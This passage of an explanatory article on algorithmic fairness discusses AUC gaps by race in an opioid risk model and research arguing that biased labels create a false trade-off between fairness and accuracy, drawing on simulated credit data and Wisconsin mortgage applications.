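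A narrower gap in AUC also does not show that the model is fair. The AUC for Black patients compares them only with one another, so it would be the same if the model overstated every Black patient's risk by 10 percentage points. The labels may also be biased, because they record prescriptions and earlier research has found that Black patients have worse access to opioids. A Black patient whose doctor refuses to renew a prescription may therefore be labeled a success.

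Ladhania and colleagues say their findings are consistent with unequal treatment earlier on but don't prove it. They recommend adding a matched analysis whenever researchers report AUCs by group. If a gap remains after matching, they suggest looking for missing information, such as patients' income or insurance, because the recorded covariates don't fully explain the gap.

### Accuracy on corrected data

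A model loses measured accuracy whenever it disagrees with an unjust decision in the labels, whether an auditor tests it on matched people or on everyone. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) argue in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* that this is why fairer models seem less accurate. They propose testing models on data from the ideal world that warping is meant to reconstruct, where the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome.

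Researchers simulated 25 sets of credit data, each with a biased version and an ideal version. They trained models on the biased data, with increasing penalties for differences between the groups' average predictions. As those differences shrank, the AUC fell on biased test data but rose on the ideal data and on test data corrected with fairadapt or warping.

The researchers repeated the test on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9 percent of white applicants and 48.6 percent of Black applicants. The pattern was the same, but AUC changed only slightly. They also trained and tested ordinary models, without a penalty, on each version of the data.

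| Training and test data | Gap in predicted approvals | False positive gap | Predictive parity gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.1 points | 16.0 points | 10.9 points | 0.716 |
| Corrected with fairadapt | 1.1 points | 0.9 points | 1.0 point | 0.712 |
| Corrected by warping | 0.6 points | 1.2 points | 2.5 points | 0.713 |

The gaps on all three criteria nearly vanished together because the corrected data give both races almost the same approval rate, which removes the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity. The AUCs are less informative because each row uses different labels.

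The simulation is good evidence that biased labels can create a false trade-off, because the researchers knew the ideal labels. Legast and colleagues reached a similar result by adding known biases to real data. The Wisconsin test is weaker evidence because nobody knows the ideal labels there. The researchers used fairadapt and warping to produce substitutes, and both methods are designed to give the two races equal outcomes. A model pushed towards equal approval rates will tend to agree better with such labels.

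The result also depends on which ideal the lender chooses. Leininger and colleagues treat every effect of race on approval as unjust, including effects that run through debt, but acknowledge that others may consider some of these routes legitimate. In the earlier lending example, exempting income produced corrected approval rates of 89 percent for white applicants and 83 percent for Black applicants. Forcing a model to approve both groups at the same rate would again reduce its accuracy, measured against those corrected labels.

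The correction also depends on the causal graph. The Wisconsin graph included loan amount, loan purpose, debt ratio, age and sex. A lender that considered credit scores a legitimate reason for refusal could not exempt them from the correction, because the public mortgage files omit credit scores. A lender that reports a model's accuracy on corrected data should therefore also publish the graph and say which effects of race the correction removed.
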